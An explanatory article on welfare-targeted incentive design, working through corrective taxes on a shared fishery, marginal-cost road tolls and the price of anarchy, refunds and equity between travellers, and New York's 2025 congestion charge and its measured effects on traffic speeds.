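# Incentive designers who maximise the welfare of the agents they regulate: road tolls, fisheries, oligopolies and income taxes

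## Designers, agents and three kinds of objective

Incentive design is the branch of game theory and public economics that studies how one party can change the rewards in a game so that players acting in their own interests reach a better outcome. A city charges drivers to enter its centre, a fisheries ministry taxes the catch, and a government sets income tax rates, which affect how much people work. The party that sets the charge is the incentive designer, and the drivers, fishers and workers are the agents. The designer can influence the agents' choices only by changing what each choice is worth to them.

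Some designers want revenue, and some want a particular pattern of behaviour, such as taxis spread across a city in proportion to demand. A welfare-targeted designer wants the agents themselves to do well, so its payoff is a function of their rewards. Doing well could mean the largest total reward, the best outcome for whoever fares worst, or the largest total that still leaves enough fish in the sea, and each of these can lead to a different tax in the same game.

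### Two fishers on a lake

Suppose two fishers share a lake. Fisher 1 sends out $x_1$ boats and fisher 2 sends out $x_2$. Every boat on the water leaves fewer fish for the rest, so each boat earns $12 - x_1 - x_2$ after costs, and fisher $i$'s reward is

$$R_i = x_i\,(12 - x_1 - x_2).$$

If fisher 2 sends four boats, fisher 1 does best by also sending four, and the same holds the other way round. Four boats each is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Each fisher earns 16. If both sent three boats, each would earn 18, but this is not an equilibrium, because either fisher could earn 20 by sending four while the other sent three.

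The problem here is an externality, a cost or benefit that one agent's choice imposes on others and that the agent ignores. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, an introduction for the International Monetary Fund, counts externalities among the main reasons why governments intervene in the economy. On the lake, if both fishers have three boats out and one sends a fourth, each of the neighbour's three boats earns 1 less. The neighbour loses 3 in total, and the fisher who sent the extra boat bears none of that loss.

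A corrective tax is a charge equal to the harm that a choice does to others. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed in 1920 that governments should charge polluters in this way and, as Helbling notes, subsidise activities with beneficial side effects. On the lake the tax is 3 per boat. With it, the best reply to three boats is three boats, so the better arrangement becomes the equilibrium. Some economists have objected that the parties don't need a designer if they can write a contract. Helbling gives the example of a landowner who pays a polluter to emit less and comes out ahead if rents rise by more than the payment. Two fishers might well strike such a bargain, but it is harder to imagine the drivers of a large city doing so.

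After paying the tax, each fisher keeps only 9, compared with 16 when there was no tax, and the designer holds the 18 collected from the two of them. The designer can make up the fishers' loss with a refund, which returns the tax revenue to the agents who paid it. If the designer splits the revenue equally, each fisher gets back half of the tax on any extra boat, which halves the effective tax. If each fisher instead receives what the other paid, the refund does not depend on the fisher's own boats, so the tax keeps its full effect on incentives and each fisher ends up with 18.

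Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, build this kind of refund into their model by requiring taxes and subsidies to sum to zero across the agents, so that the regulator only moves money between them. They also require that no agent ends up worse off than before the intervention, a condition known as individual rationality, because companies that lose from a voluntary scheme may leave the market. The lake tax meets this condition only with the refund.

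One more tool makes such games much easier to handle. Consider the function

$$\Phi = 12(x_1 + x_2) - x_1^2 - x_2^2 - x_1x_2.$$

When either fisher alone changes the size of its fleet, $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as that fisher's reward. A single function with this property for every agent is called a potential function. Each fisher, in raising its own reward, also raises $\Phi$ without intending to, and $\Phi$ is highest at their equilibrium of four boats each. $\Phi$ does not measure how well the group is doing. If both fishers cut their fleets from four boats to three, $\Phi$ falls from 48 to 45 even though both fishers' rewards rise.

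Many games have no potential function. Slade (1994), in *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, derived the exact conditions under which the firms in an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, behave as if they were jointly maximising a "fictitious" objective of this sort. She also showed that equilibria that are not at a maximum of the function are generically unstable.

### The general form

Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating the Crowd*, state the problem in a form that covers the lake and a great deal else. Each agent has an intrinsic reward $R_i$, which the designer cannot touch: the time a commute takes, or the profit on a boat. The designer adds a modifier $\Theta$, whose shape depends on a list of adjustable numbers $w$, so that agent $i$ now plays for

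$$R_{i,w} = R_i + \Theta(w).$$

On the lake, $\Theta$ is minus 3 per boat plus the refund. The agents play the modified game and settle into a Nash equilibrium. Write $v_i(w)$ for what agent $i$ earns there, taxes and refunds included. The payoff of a welfare-targeted designer is then

$$J(w) = h\big(v_1(w), \dots, v_n(w)\big),$$

and the whole question of what the designer cares about comes down to the choice of $h$. If $h$ adds the rewards up, the designer has a utilitarian objective. If $h$ returns the smallest of them, it has a maxmin objective.

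Mguni and colleagues also let the designer subtract $\lambda$ times the total incentives it pays out. A utilitarian designer needs this term or something like it. With $\lambda = 0$ and no budget limit, the designer can raise the sum of rewards without bound by giving every agent money. With $\lambda = 1$, each unit of money counts once as an agent's gain and once as the designer's cost, so (leaving aside any discounting of the future) transfers cancel and the designer's objective depends only on the intrinsic rewards. Requiring payments to sum to zero has the same effect.

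Mathematically, this is a bilevel problem, an optimisation whose constraint is that other parties are also optimising. In lecture slides for a summer school, Schmidt (2026) describes a leader who chooses $x$ to minimise $F(x, y)$, subject to $y$ belonging to $S(x)$, the set of optimal solutions to the follower's problem for that $x$. In incentive design, $x$ is the tax and $S(x)$ is the set of Nash equilibria under that tax.

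*Bilevel optimization with sustainability perspective* (2024), a survey of applications, points out that the problem is well posed only if the follower selects one answer when several are optimal. Because games often have several equilibria, Najib and Perelli (2024) split the designer's problem in two in *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design (Full Version)*. An optimistic designer assumes the agents will play the best equilibrium and tries to make it as good as possible, while a pessimistic designer tries to improve the worst one. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, add that clusters of Nash equilibria can disappear and others appear as the designer adjusts its parameters, so a small change in a tax may cause a large change in behaviour.

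The lake has none of these problems. It satisfies a convexity condition under which there is only one equilibrium. For games of that kind, *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proves that a planner who knows the agents' costs can hit its target exactly with a flat rate per unit plus a fixed sum. The rate equals what the agent would gain from one more unit at the target. When the target is three boats each, the rate is 3, the same as the corrective tax.

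### Welfare, trajectories, and two awkward cases

The term "welfare targeted" comes from Mguni and colleagues, who contrast it with "trajectory targeted". A trajectory-targeted designer's objective depends on the path the system takes, regardless of the agents' welfare. Their example is a taxi firm that wants its freelance drivers to be where the customers are. Their welfare-targeted examples are fisheries and oligopolies under optimal taxation, maxmin problems, and a traffic manager who minimises everyone's travel time.

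The kind of objective depends on what enters the designer's payoff, so a designer who sets road tolls is not necessarily maximising drivers' welfare. In the paper's experiment with tolls on part of London's road network, the planner's payoff measures how evenly traffic spreads over certain roads, which is a trajectory goal. Drivers' total returns also rose, but they were not part of the planner's payoff.

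Two entries on the welfare-targeted list fit it imperfectly. One is the fishery designer, who maximises the firms' welfare while trying to keep the fish stock above a minimum, or floor. The size of the stock is part of the game's state, not of anyone's reward, so the floor adds a trajectory goal to a welfare goal. This is a legitimate combination. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, a survey by Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), allows social welfare to depend on outcomes as well as on the agents' utilities, and gives the example of a traffic planner who might weigh pollution together with fair waiting times. But a designer with a floor may reject a policy that every agent prefers, which a designer who looked only at rewards, and preferred them higher, would never do. The rewards already account for the fish, as future catches, if they extend far enough ahead and the designer's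 model of the stock is accurate. A floor is a sensible precaution for a designer who doubts either condition.

Maxmin is the other awkward entry. Mguni and colleagues describe it as worst-case optimisation, obtained "by setting h = -1". Taken literally, this makes $h$ a constant, so the designer would have no reason to prefer one choice over another. They more likely mean a minus sign in front of the agents' rewards, so that the designer gains what the agents lose. The term fits that reading, because the agents do the best they can against an opponent who makes conditions as bad as possible. In Schmidt's example, the authorities close some drug-smuggling routes to make the smugglers' maximum flow as small as they can.

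In welfare economics, though, maxmin means nearly the reverse, with the designer acting in the agents' interest and raising the reward of whichever agent is worst off. This designer fits the formal template, which requires $h$ to be continuous, because the minimum is a continuous function of the rewards. This is the maxmin designer that matters for tax policy, and the term "maxmin objective" is best kept for it.

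### Four policies, four choices

A small example shows how much these designers can differ. Suppose there are two agents and four possible policies, and the designer has worked out the equilibrium under each policy. Rewards are measured after all taxes and refunds.

| Policy | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum | Worst-off | Stock left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 20 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 11 | 5 | 50 |
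| C | 5.6 | 5.1 | 10.7 | 5.1 | 40 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 30 |

The utilitarian designer picks A, for a total reward of 12. The maxmin designer picks C, where the worse-off agent gets 5.1. A designer who maximises the sum but insists on a stock of at least 45 picks B, because no other policy meets that requirement, and the total reward is one unit lower than under A. The designer with the minus sign, who wants the sum as low as possible, picks D.

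The maxmin designer chooses C over B, which takes 0.4 from agent 1 to give 0.1 to agent 2 and loses ten units of stock that the designer does not count. A weighted sum, which Yan and colleagues treat alongside the plain one, is a softer way to favour agent 2. Under this objective, the designer moves from A to B once agent 2's share of the weight passes four sevenths, and from B to C once it passes four fifths. No positive weights make the designer choose D, since both agents prefer B.

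Individual rationality, the requirement that no agent lose relative to the status quo, can also change the choice of policy. If D is the status quo, policy A takes agent 2 from 4 to 2, so a utilitarian designer bound by this requirement must reject A and choose B. This designer chooses the same policy as the designer with the floor, even though it does not care about fish and has no special concern for the worst-off.

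Much of the conflict between the utilitarian and the maxmin designer comes from an unstated assumption that money cannot move freely between agents. If agent 1 could give 4 units to agent 2 under policy A without anyone changing their behaviour, the rewards would be (6, 6), which is better for agent 2 than any other policy in the table and no worse for agent 1. Both designers would then choose A, and only the stock floor would still rule it out. Transfers usually do change behaviour, as the badly split refund on the lake did, and the dispute over maxmin income taxes is largely about how much.

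### Private information and revenue

The lake tax works because the designer knows that the right number is 3. Mguni and colleagues assume more generally that the designer knows the agents' intrinsic rewards or has a good enough proxy for them. In mechanism design, a neighbouring field, the designer does not know the agents' preferences and, as Thoma and colleagues describe it, writes rules and payments under which the agents reveal them truthfully. Najib and Perelli point out that a mechanism designer also builds the game from scratch, while the designer in what they call equilibrium design can only modify the incentives in an existing game. Their example of equilibrium design is road pricing in London.

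If the designer has full knowledge, the refunded lake tax maximises total reward, balances its budget and leaves nobody worse off. Yan and colleagues cite impossibility results showing that, in certain classes of games with private information, no mechanism can do all three.

Vasileiou and colleagues take a middle course, in which the planner learns the agents' preferences from their responses to charges, without asking them. It alternates between charges chosen to draw informative responses and charges that are best under its current estimate, and its estimation error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. The agents in this model answer every charge with that round's equilibrium, so none of them tries to mislead the planner now in the hope of a lower tax later, as real companies might.

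A designer who seeks revenue solves the same bilevel problem with a different payoff. In the lake example, the tax that raises the most revenue is 6 per boat. Each fisher then sends out two boats and keeps 4, while the designer collects 24. The total is 32, the same as the fishers earned with no tax, but three quarters of it now goes to the designer. In practice, designers often have both motives. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an electricity company that lowers prices at certain hours to flatten peak demand, hoping to improve both social welfare and its own profit.

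## Road tolls that minimise total travel time

A single car makes no noticeable difference to the traffic of a large city, whereas each fisher on the lake could see that one more boat would change the catch. Most of the theory of tolls therefore treats traffic as a continuous flow of negligibly small drivers. These drivers are still playing a game against one another, and the incentive designer is the road authority, which can set a toll on each road.

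The standard account of how drivers choose routes goes back to the traffic researcher John Wardrop. Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies*, recount his two 1952 criteria. Under the first, travellers choose their routes independently and settle into a pattern where every route in use between two places takes the same time and no unused route would be quicker. This is called a Wardrop equilibrium, and it corresponds to a Nash equilibrium with so many travellers that each has a negligible effect on traffic. Under the second, a central controller assigns routes to minimise the average journey time. An authority that wants to minimise total travel time needs tolls that lead drivers, choosing independently, to the pattern the controller would assign.

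When drivers each choose the fastest route for themselves, total travel time can be higher than necessary, even with only two roads. Pigou discussed such a case in 1920, and *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) gives its simplest form. A long road takes an hour however many people use it. A short road takes $x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the drivers are on it. The short road is never slower than the long one, so everybody takes it and spends an hour. If half the drivers took the long road instead, they would still spend an hour, but the other half would need only 30 minutes. The average journey would fall from an hour to 45 minutes, and nobody's journey would get longer.

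### The marginal-cost toll

Suppose a road takes $t(x)$ when $x$ drivers use it. The drivers on it spend $x\,t(x)$ in total, and a little more traffic adds

$$\frac{d}{dx}\big[x\,t(x)\big] = t(x) + x\,t'(x).$$

The first term is the newcomer's own travel time. The second is the externality, the delay that the newcomer causes to everyone else on the road. Like the corrective tax in the lake example, the marginal-cost toll equals the externality, $x\,t'(x)$, computed at the traffic levels that the authority wants to bring about.

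Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, showed why such tolls work and called them "efficiency tolls". If $x\,t(x)$ is convex, total travel time is minimised when the sum of $t(x) + x\,t'(x)$ along a route is equal on all routes in use between two places and no lower on any unused one. If every driver values an hour at one unit of money, this sum is a driver's travel time plus toll, so the same condition defines a Wardrop equilibrium among tolled drivers. Boyce and colleagues also credit an earlier formulation to William Vickrey, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on incentives.

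On Pigou's roads, the authority wants half the drivers on the short road, where $t' = 1$, so the toll is 1/2. Drivers on the short road spend half an hour and pay 1/2, while drivers on the long road spend an hour and pay nothing. Time plus toll is 1 on both roads, so nobody has a reason to switch.

Beckmann and colleagues also found the function that untolled drivers minimise without meaning to:

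$$\Phi = \sum_{\text{roads}} \int_0^{x} t(s)\,ds.$$

If a few drivers move from road A to road B, $\Phi$ changes by B's travel time minus A's for each of them, which is also the change in each driver's own travel time. So $\Phi$ is a potential function, with the sign reversed because drivers want less time whereas fishers wanted more profit. It differs from total travel time because it adds drivers one at a time and counts each one's travel time before later drivers slow the road. On Pigou's roads, $\Phi = x^2/2 + 1 - x$, which keeps falling until all the drivers are on the short road. Total travel time is $x^2 + 1 - x$, which is lowest when half the drivers are on the short road.

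Suppose the authority now charges $s\,t'(s)$ whenever the traffic on a road is $s$. Each driver still considers only their own costs, but the integrand becomes $t(s) + s\,t'(s)$. This is the derivative of $s\,t(s)$, so the integral is $x\,t(x)$ and the new $\Phi$ is total travel time.

A toll that varies with traffic has a practical advantage over a fixed one. To compute the fixed toll, the authority must know the optimal flow, and therefore how many people want to travel. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) illustrates this problem with Pigou's roads. If the number of drivers is $\mu$, the marginal-cost toll on the short road is the smaller of $\mu$ and 1/2, so an authority that expects 0.4 units of traffic sets a toll of 0.4. If one unit travels instead, 0.6 of it takes the short road and total time is 0.76, slightly above the minimum of 0.75. On these two roads a flat toll of 1/2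 would have been optimal at every level of demand, but a fixed toll seldom works this well in larger networks. *Stability and optimality of multi-scale transportation networks with distributed dynamic tolls* (2018) proves that tolls based on the current flow on each road bring traffic close to the optimum, even if the authority knows neither the demand nor the optimal flow.

### How much time a toll can save

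The price of anarchy is the total travel time at equilibrium divided by the smallest possible total. For Pigou's roads, it is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that it is at most 4/3 in any network where each road's travel time has the form $ax + b$, however many roads there are or places people travel between.

The argument adds the traffic in two halves. Let $C$ be the total travel time without tolls, and halve the equilibrium flow on every road. This is the best way to route half the traffic, and its total time is at least $C/4$, because the part due to congestion falls to a quarter and the rest falls to a half. At the halved flow, adding traffic to a road raises total time at the rate $2a(x/2) + b = ax + b$, which is the road's travel time at the full untolled equilibrium. This rate never falls as traffic is added, so the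 second half adds at least $C/2$. Any routing of all the traffic must then take at least $3C/4$.

Real roads slow down more abruptly than this. If the short road takes $x^4$ hours, untolled drivers still all use it and spend an hour each. Total time is lowest, at 0.465, when about 67% of them use the short road, which then takes 0.2 hours. A toll worth 0.8 hours achieves this. Roughgarden gives about 2.15 as the worst-case ratio of untolled to minimum total time for delay functions of this degree, which transport planners commonly use. With steeper functions the ratio has no upper limit. The possible saving therefore depends on how sharply roads clog, not on the size of the network.

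### When nobody returns the money

Each driver on Pigou's roads bears a cost of 1 with or without the toll. The authority collects 1/2 from half the drivers, or 1/4 in all, which equals the value of the time saved. Drivers therefore gain only if the authority returns this money to them. If it pays everyone 1/4, the cost per driver falls to 3/4. An equal split weakened the tax on the lake because each fisher recovered half of their own tax, but it barely weakens the toll because a driver among a hundred thousand recovers only a hundred-thousandth of their own payment.

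If refunds are impractical, tolls count as a cost to drivers. For this case, Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005) proved in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* that marginal-cost tolls never leave drivers better off than no tolls, provided that everyone travels between the same origin and destination and delays have the form $ax + b$. A tolled road with traffic $x$ costs each driver $2ax + b$, the same as an untolled road with traffic $2x$. Tolled drivers are therefore as badly off as untolled drivers would be with twice as much traffic, and more traffic never shortens the journey.

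Tolls other than marginal-cost tolls can still help drivers, and the standard example is Braess's paradox. Drivers have two routes to work, each with one stretch that takes $x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of them use it and another that always takes an hour. They split evenly and spend an hour and a half. Then the city opens a link that takes no time and lets drivers use both congestible stretches. Everyone takes this route and now spends two hours. A toll of 1/2 on the link empties it, so journeys go back to an hour and a half and nobody pays. Marginal-cost tolls would instead fall on the two congestible stretches, and each driver would spend an hour and a half and pay a toll of 1/2, which is no better than two hours without tolls.

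A toll so high that nobody pays it has the same effect as closing the road. Cole and colleagues proved that, with linear delays, the best tolls never reduce drivers' costs more than closing the right roads does, and neither can cut those costs by more than a factor of 4/3. They also showed that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee costs within a factor smaller than 4/3 of those under the best tolls. Charging no tolls already guarantees a factor of 4/3.

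These results concern fixed charges. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* gets below 4/3 by raising the roads' delay functions, so the added delay can depend on the traffic. On Pigou's roads, for example, the short road could have no added delay until half the drivers are on it and a prohibitive delay beyond that. Half the drivers would then take half an hour and half would take an hour, with no added delay for anyone. This amounts to a quota, and somebody would have to decide who gets the short road.

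### A handful of drivers, or a handful of tolls

The continuous model has one equilibrium travel time for each road. With only a few drivers, each of whom affects travel times, there may be several equilibria, and the marginal-cost toll can make a bad one stable.

Marginal-cost tolls can keep drivers on inefficient routes that they would abandon if there were no tolls. Suppose there are two drivers and two roads, A and B, each of which takes one hour for a single driver and two hours if both use it. Driver 1 lives next to A and can reach B only by a detour of 1.9 hours. Driver 2 lives next to B and has the same detour to A. If each takes the nearby road, their total travel time is 2 hours. If each takes the far road, they travel for 2.9 hours each, or 5.8 in total. Without tolls, driver 1 would switch to A, because sharing it with driver 2 takes only 2 hours. The marginal-cost toll on a shared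 road is equivalent to one hour, the delay that each driver causes the other. With this toll, switching is equivalent to 3 hours of travel, so neither driver switches and the total stays at 5.8 hours.

Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, 2019) computed the worst case for several kinds of toll when delays are linear and the number of drivers is finite. Paccagnan and Gairing (*In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, 2021) also reported the last entry under "Toll" and proved that no better toll exists.

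| Toll | Worst equilibrium total time, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|
| Marginal-cost toll | 3.00 |
| None | 2.50 |
| Best fixed toll that uses only the road's own delay function | 2.15 |
| Best toll that varies with traffic and uses only the road's own delay function | 2.012 |
| Best toll with full information about the network | 2 |

Paccagnan and Gairing also showed that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor better than 2, even if it assigns every driver's route. Using tolls instead of assigning routes therefore doesn't worsen the designer's worst-case guarantee.

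If the network stays fixed while the number of drivers grows and each driver's influence shrinks, the equilibria approach those of the continuous model, and marginal-cost tolls become optimal again. The factor of 2 also falls close to 1 for the delay functions that planners fit to actual roads, where congestion adds little to the uncongested travel time. Paccagnan and Gairing caution, however, that the convergence may take a very large number of drivers, and that a few vehicles can noticeably change the traffic in a city centre with narrow streets.

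A more common difficulty is that the authority can charge on only some roads. Suppose a motorway takes $x$ hours and a parallel street takes $1/2 + x$, where $x$ is the share of drivers on that road. Without tolls, three quarters of the drivers use the motorway and total time is 0.75. Total time is lowest, at about 0.72, when 62.5% use the motorway, and the marginal-cost tolls are 0.625 on the motorway and 0.375 on the street. An authority that can toll only the motorway should charge the difference, 0.25, which produces the same split. If it charges the full 0.625, more than half the drivers take the street and total time rises to 0.79, more than with no toll.

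When traffic is fixed and there are only two roads, one toll is enough to minimise total travel time. But if Pigou's network gains a second short road that the authority cannot toll, and the number of drivers doubles, the best toll on the first short road recovers only half of the possible saving. Finding the best partial tolls in a large network is a bilevel problem called the "second-best congestion tolling problem". *Differentiable Bilevel Programming for Stackelberg Congestion Games* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2022) cites proofs that many bilevel problems are strongly NP-hard. Practical methods often start from the marginal-cost tolls and adjust them by comparing the resulting traffic with the optimum, and newer ones learn tolls by simulating how drivers respond. *Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks* (2025) notes that researchers have also mainly used heuristics for cordon pricing, where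 drivers pay to enter a zone, as in New York.

### Drivers who value time differently

So far, every driver has valued an hour at 1. Suppose instead that the value of an hour varies evenly across drivers from 0 to 2, so the average is still 1. A toll of 1/2 on Pigou's short road still splits the traffic in half, because saving half an hour is worth the toll only to drivers who value an hour at more than 1.

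*Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2003) considers drivers who share one origin and one destination but value time differently. It proves that if every driver cares at least slightly about money, some set of tolls, one per road and the same for everybody, makes the traffic pattern with the least total travel time an equilibrium. Earlier extensions of the marginal-cost toll had required different drivers to pay different amounts on the same road. The proof doesn't construct the tolls, but Cole and colleagues could compute them when there are finitely many types of driver and delays are convex. Researchers have since characterised completely which steady traffic patterns tolls can bring about among such drivers, according to *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows* (2026), but traffic that changes over the day is less well understood.

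When drivers value their time differently, minimising total time may not be the right aim, because the sum of their rewards depends on whose hours the toll saves. If the authority weights each hour by its value to the driver who spends it, the best toll in this example is 2/3, and only 42% of drivers use the short road. Total time is slightly higher than under the toll of 1/2, but the value of the time lost is lower (0.615 rather than 0.625). Minimising total time and maximising the sum of rewards lead to the same toll when everyone values time equally, but to different tolls here.

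The gains are also uneven. With a toll of 1/2 and no refund, the cost to a driver who values an hour at 2 falls from 2 to 1.5. Drivers who value an hour at less than 1 take the long road and are no better or worse off than before. If the value of time rises with income, the toll helps only the richer half of drivers.

### Refunds, and the traveller who is worst off

Tolls without refunds always increase wealth inequality when everyone makes the same trip and values time in proportion to income, according to an earlier "Inequity Theorem" cited by Jalota, Solovey and colleagues (2021) in *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes*. They show that refunds can undo this effect. Whenever tolls lower the total cost of travel time, with each hour weighted by its value to the driver, some set of refunds leaves every group of travellers at least as well off as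 before the tolls.

Let $C_0$ be the total cost of time without tolls, $C_\tau$ the cost with them, and $\Pi$ the revenue. Drivers bear $C_0$ without tolls and $C_\tau + \Pi$ with them, so returning everyone to their old position takes a net $\Pi - (C_0 - C_\tau)$. The authority holds $\Pi$, so it has $C_0 - C_\tau$ left over. In the example with a toll of 1/2, this surplus is 3/8 per driver. For everyone to gain equally, drivers on the long road must each receive 3/8, while a driver who values an hour at 2 has already gained 1/2 and must pay 1/8 on top of the toll. Jalota and colleagues prove that dividing the surplus equally never increases wealth inequality compared with having no tolls.

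To make a payment of this sort, the authority must know each traveller's income, value of time and trip. Jalota and colleagues assume that it does and describe their results as theoretical limits. But a driver who would owe 1/8 has an incentive to claim to be in no hurry. The authority can pay a flat refund without this information, and in this example the refund also benefits everyone, because the toll leaves nobody worse off even before it is paid.

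The difference between a maxmin manager, who cares only about the worst-off traveller, and a utilitarian one depends on how the toll revenue is refunded. Suppose the worst-off traveller is the poorest, and so has the lowest value of time. This person takes the long road whatever the toll, so the manager can help them only through the refund. If everyone must get the same refund, the maxmin manager sets the toll that raises the most money.

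| Designer's aim | Toll | Share on short road | Total time | Cost of time, weighted by value | Flat refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No toll | 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Least total time | 1/2 | 50% | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.250 |
| Least weighted cost (utilitarian) | 2/3 | 42% | 0.756 | 0.615 | 0.282 |
| Best outcome for the poorest (maxmin) | 8/9 | 33% | 0.778 | 0.630 | 0.296 |

If the manager can target refunds at particular people while leaving nobody worse off than before the toll, the disagreement disappears. The poorest traveller can then receive the whole surplus, $C_0 - C_\tau$, which is largest when the weighted cost of time is smallest, so the maxmin manager also charges 2/3. Jalota and colleagues prove more generally that, among schemes that leave nobody worse off, a single scheme can achieve both the lowest total cost and the lowest inequality. When the Gini coefficient measures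 inequality, the best refunds follow a max-min rule across income groups. Without refunds, the maxmin manager cannot make the poorest traveller on Pigou's roads better off. If traffic also slowed the long road, a toll on the short road would harm that traveller, and the manager would not charge one.

Requiring that no traveller end up worse off can limit how much a maxmin manager helps the poor. In one of Jalota and colleagues' examples, poor travellers face Pigou's two roads, while rich travellers make a different trip on their own road, which takes half an hour. The best tolls and refunds cut the average journey of the poor to three quarters of an hour, but that time is still worth a larger share of their income than the rich lose on their trip. The rich have no other road, so a toll on theirs would change nobody's route and save no time. A manager who must leave every traveller at least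 as well off would have to refund all the revenue to the rich. Without that condition, a maxmin manager would charge the toll and give the proceeds to the poor.

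## New York's congestion charge

On 5 January 2025 New York became the first city in the United States to charge drivers for entering its centre. The toll for a passenger car entering Manhattan south of 60th Street is $9 a day between 5am and 9pm on weekdays, or between 9am and 9pm at weekends, and a quarter of that overnight. The highways along the two rivers are free. The toll is between $14.40 and $21.60 for trucks and buses, 75 cents a trip for taxis and $1.50 a trip for ride-hailing cars (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*). The revenue goes to the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), the state agency that runs the city's subways and buses and two commuter railroads.

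William Vickrey, an early theorist of road tolls, proposed a Manhattan charge in the 1950s. Congress blocked one plan in 1977, and another failed in the state assembly in 2008. The state legislature authorised a charge in 2019, and the MTA's board approved a rate of $15. Governor Kathy Hochul suspended the plan in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start, and revived it in November at $9. The rate will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

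### What the law asks for

The legislature gave its reasons in the law itself. The New York State Senate's *Legislative findings and declaration* (2019) begins with failing subway tracks, signals and power supplies, and the need for a stable source of money to repair them. It then turns to congestion, whose cost to the region the legislature put at more than $100 billion over five years, and notes that traffic in Midtown averaged 4.7 miles per hour.

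The section that creates the toll, in the New York State Senate's *Central business district toll*, gives raising revenue and reducing traffic as goals but sets a number only for revenue. The toll must "at minimum" bring in enough, after costs, to fund $15 billion of capital projects. Planners later added traffic targets, which Mass Transit's *Environmental Assessment for New York MTA's proposed Congestion Pricing Program released* lists as at least 5% fewer miles driven in the zone each day and at least 10% fewer vehicles entering it.

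None of these targets is a function of the drivers' rewards. The traffic targets are trajectory goals, and the $15 billion is a minimum, like the fishery's stock floor. A toll could meet all of them and still leave drivers as a group worse off.

Minimising total travel time would be a poor goal for New York. Everyone on Pigou's two roads has to drive, but New Yorkers can take the train or stay at home, and total driving time is lowest when nobody drives. A utilitarian designer therefore has to weigh the delay each car causes against the value of the trip to the person making it.

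### Faster roads, and a shrinking estimate

The most detailed study of the charge is *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, August 2026 version), by a team from Google, Stanford and Yale. It uses speeds from anonymised Google Maps trips, which cover the whole metropolitan area and make it possible to detect changes of less than 1%.

Speeds on roads in the zone rose 18% in the first two months, from 8.2 to 9.7 miles per hour, but traffic in most other cities also sped up that winter, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. The researchers therefore use a generalised synthetic control. This method extracts the fluctuations in speed that large American cities share, measures how strongly New York responded to each of them before the toll, and projects what New York's speeds would have been without the toll. The estimated effect is the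 difference between the actual and projected speeds, which would also include the effect of anything else that happened only in New York at the same time.

By this measure, roads in the zone were 11% faster than they would have been without the charge. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% afterwards. Cook and colleagues think some drivers came back once they found that driving had become quicker. When a city widens a road, new drivers can use up the whole gain in speed, but drivers have to keep paying a toll, so speeds in the zone settled above their old level.

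The headline figure in the first draft, from March 2025, was 15% because the data stopped in February 2025. Most of the other estimates also shrank after that draft.

| Estimated rise in speed | March 2025 draft | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Roads in the zone | 15% | 11% |
| Trips into the zone | 8% | 3.7% |
| Trips within the zone | 8% | 4% |
| Trips out of the zone | 3% | 6.2% |
| Trips wholly outside the zone | 1% | 0.4–1.9% |
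| Outside roads where at least 80% of drivers go through the zone | 16% | 6.4% |

Returning drivers can explain only part of this, since the estimate for the main approach roads fell by more than half, while the estimate for the zone fell by about a quarter. Two winter months were probably too little data for effects this small. The draft also reported that traffic on roads in the Bronx slowed by 2.5%, but the later version finds little evidence of slowdowns anywhere.

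### Why drivers who pay nothing gain most

Drivers heading for Manhattan share most of their route with people going elsewhere. Cook and colleagues measure this overlap with co-occurrence, the proportion of drivers on a stretch of road who also pass through the zone. If the toll removes a tenth of all trips to the zone, a road with a co-occurrence of 50% loses a twentieth of its cars, and the remaining drivers move faster. Speeds on highways and main roads rose by 1% to 1.5% even where co-occurrence was below 20%.

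A small drop in traffic can raise speeds a lot on a road that is close to jamming. In their first draft, Cook and colleagues compared the Queensboro Bridge with the Holland Tunnel. The density of cars fell by a similar amount on both, but speeds rose by over 5 miles per hour more on the bridge, where traffic had been at the density at which each extra car slows the others most.

In the earlier motorway example, too high a toll pushed drivers onto the parallel street. But most of New York's untolled roads lead to the tolled ones, so a toll on entering the zone reduces traffic on both. In a survey before the launch, 90% of economists agreed that the charge would substantially reduce congestion in the zone, but most were unsure about its effect on the roads just outside.

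Drivers who pay the toll benefit less than these speeds suggest. In the first draft, the average trip into the zone took 36 minutes. A 3.7% rise in speed cuts that by 1.3 minutes, and the 6.2% rise saves another 2.1 minutes on the journey home if it is equally long. A commuter therefore pays $9 to save about three and a half minutes a day, which is worthwhile only for someone who values an hour at about $160 or more.

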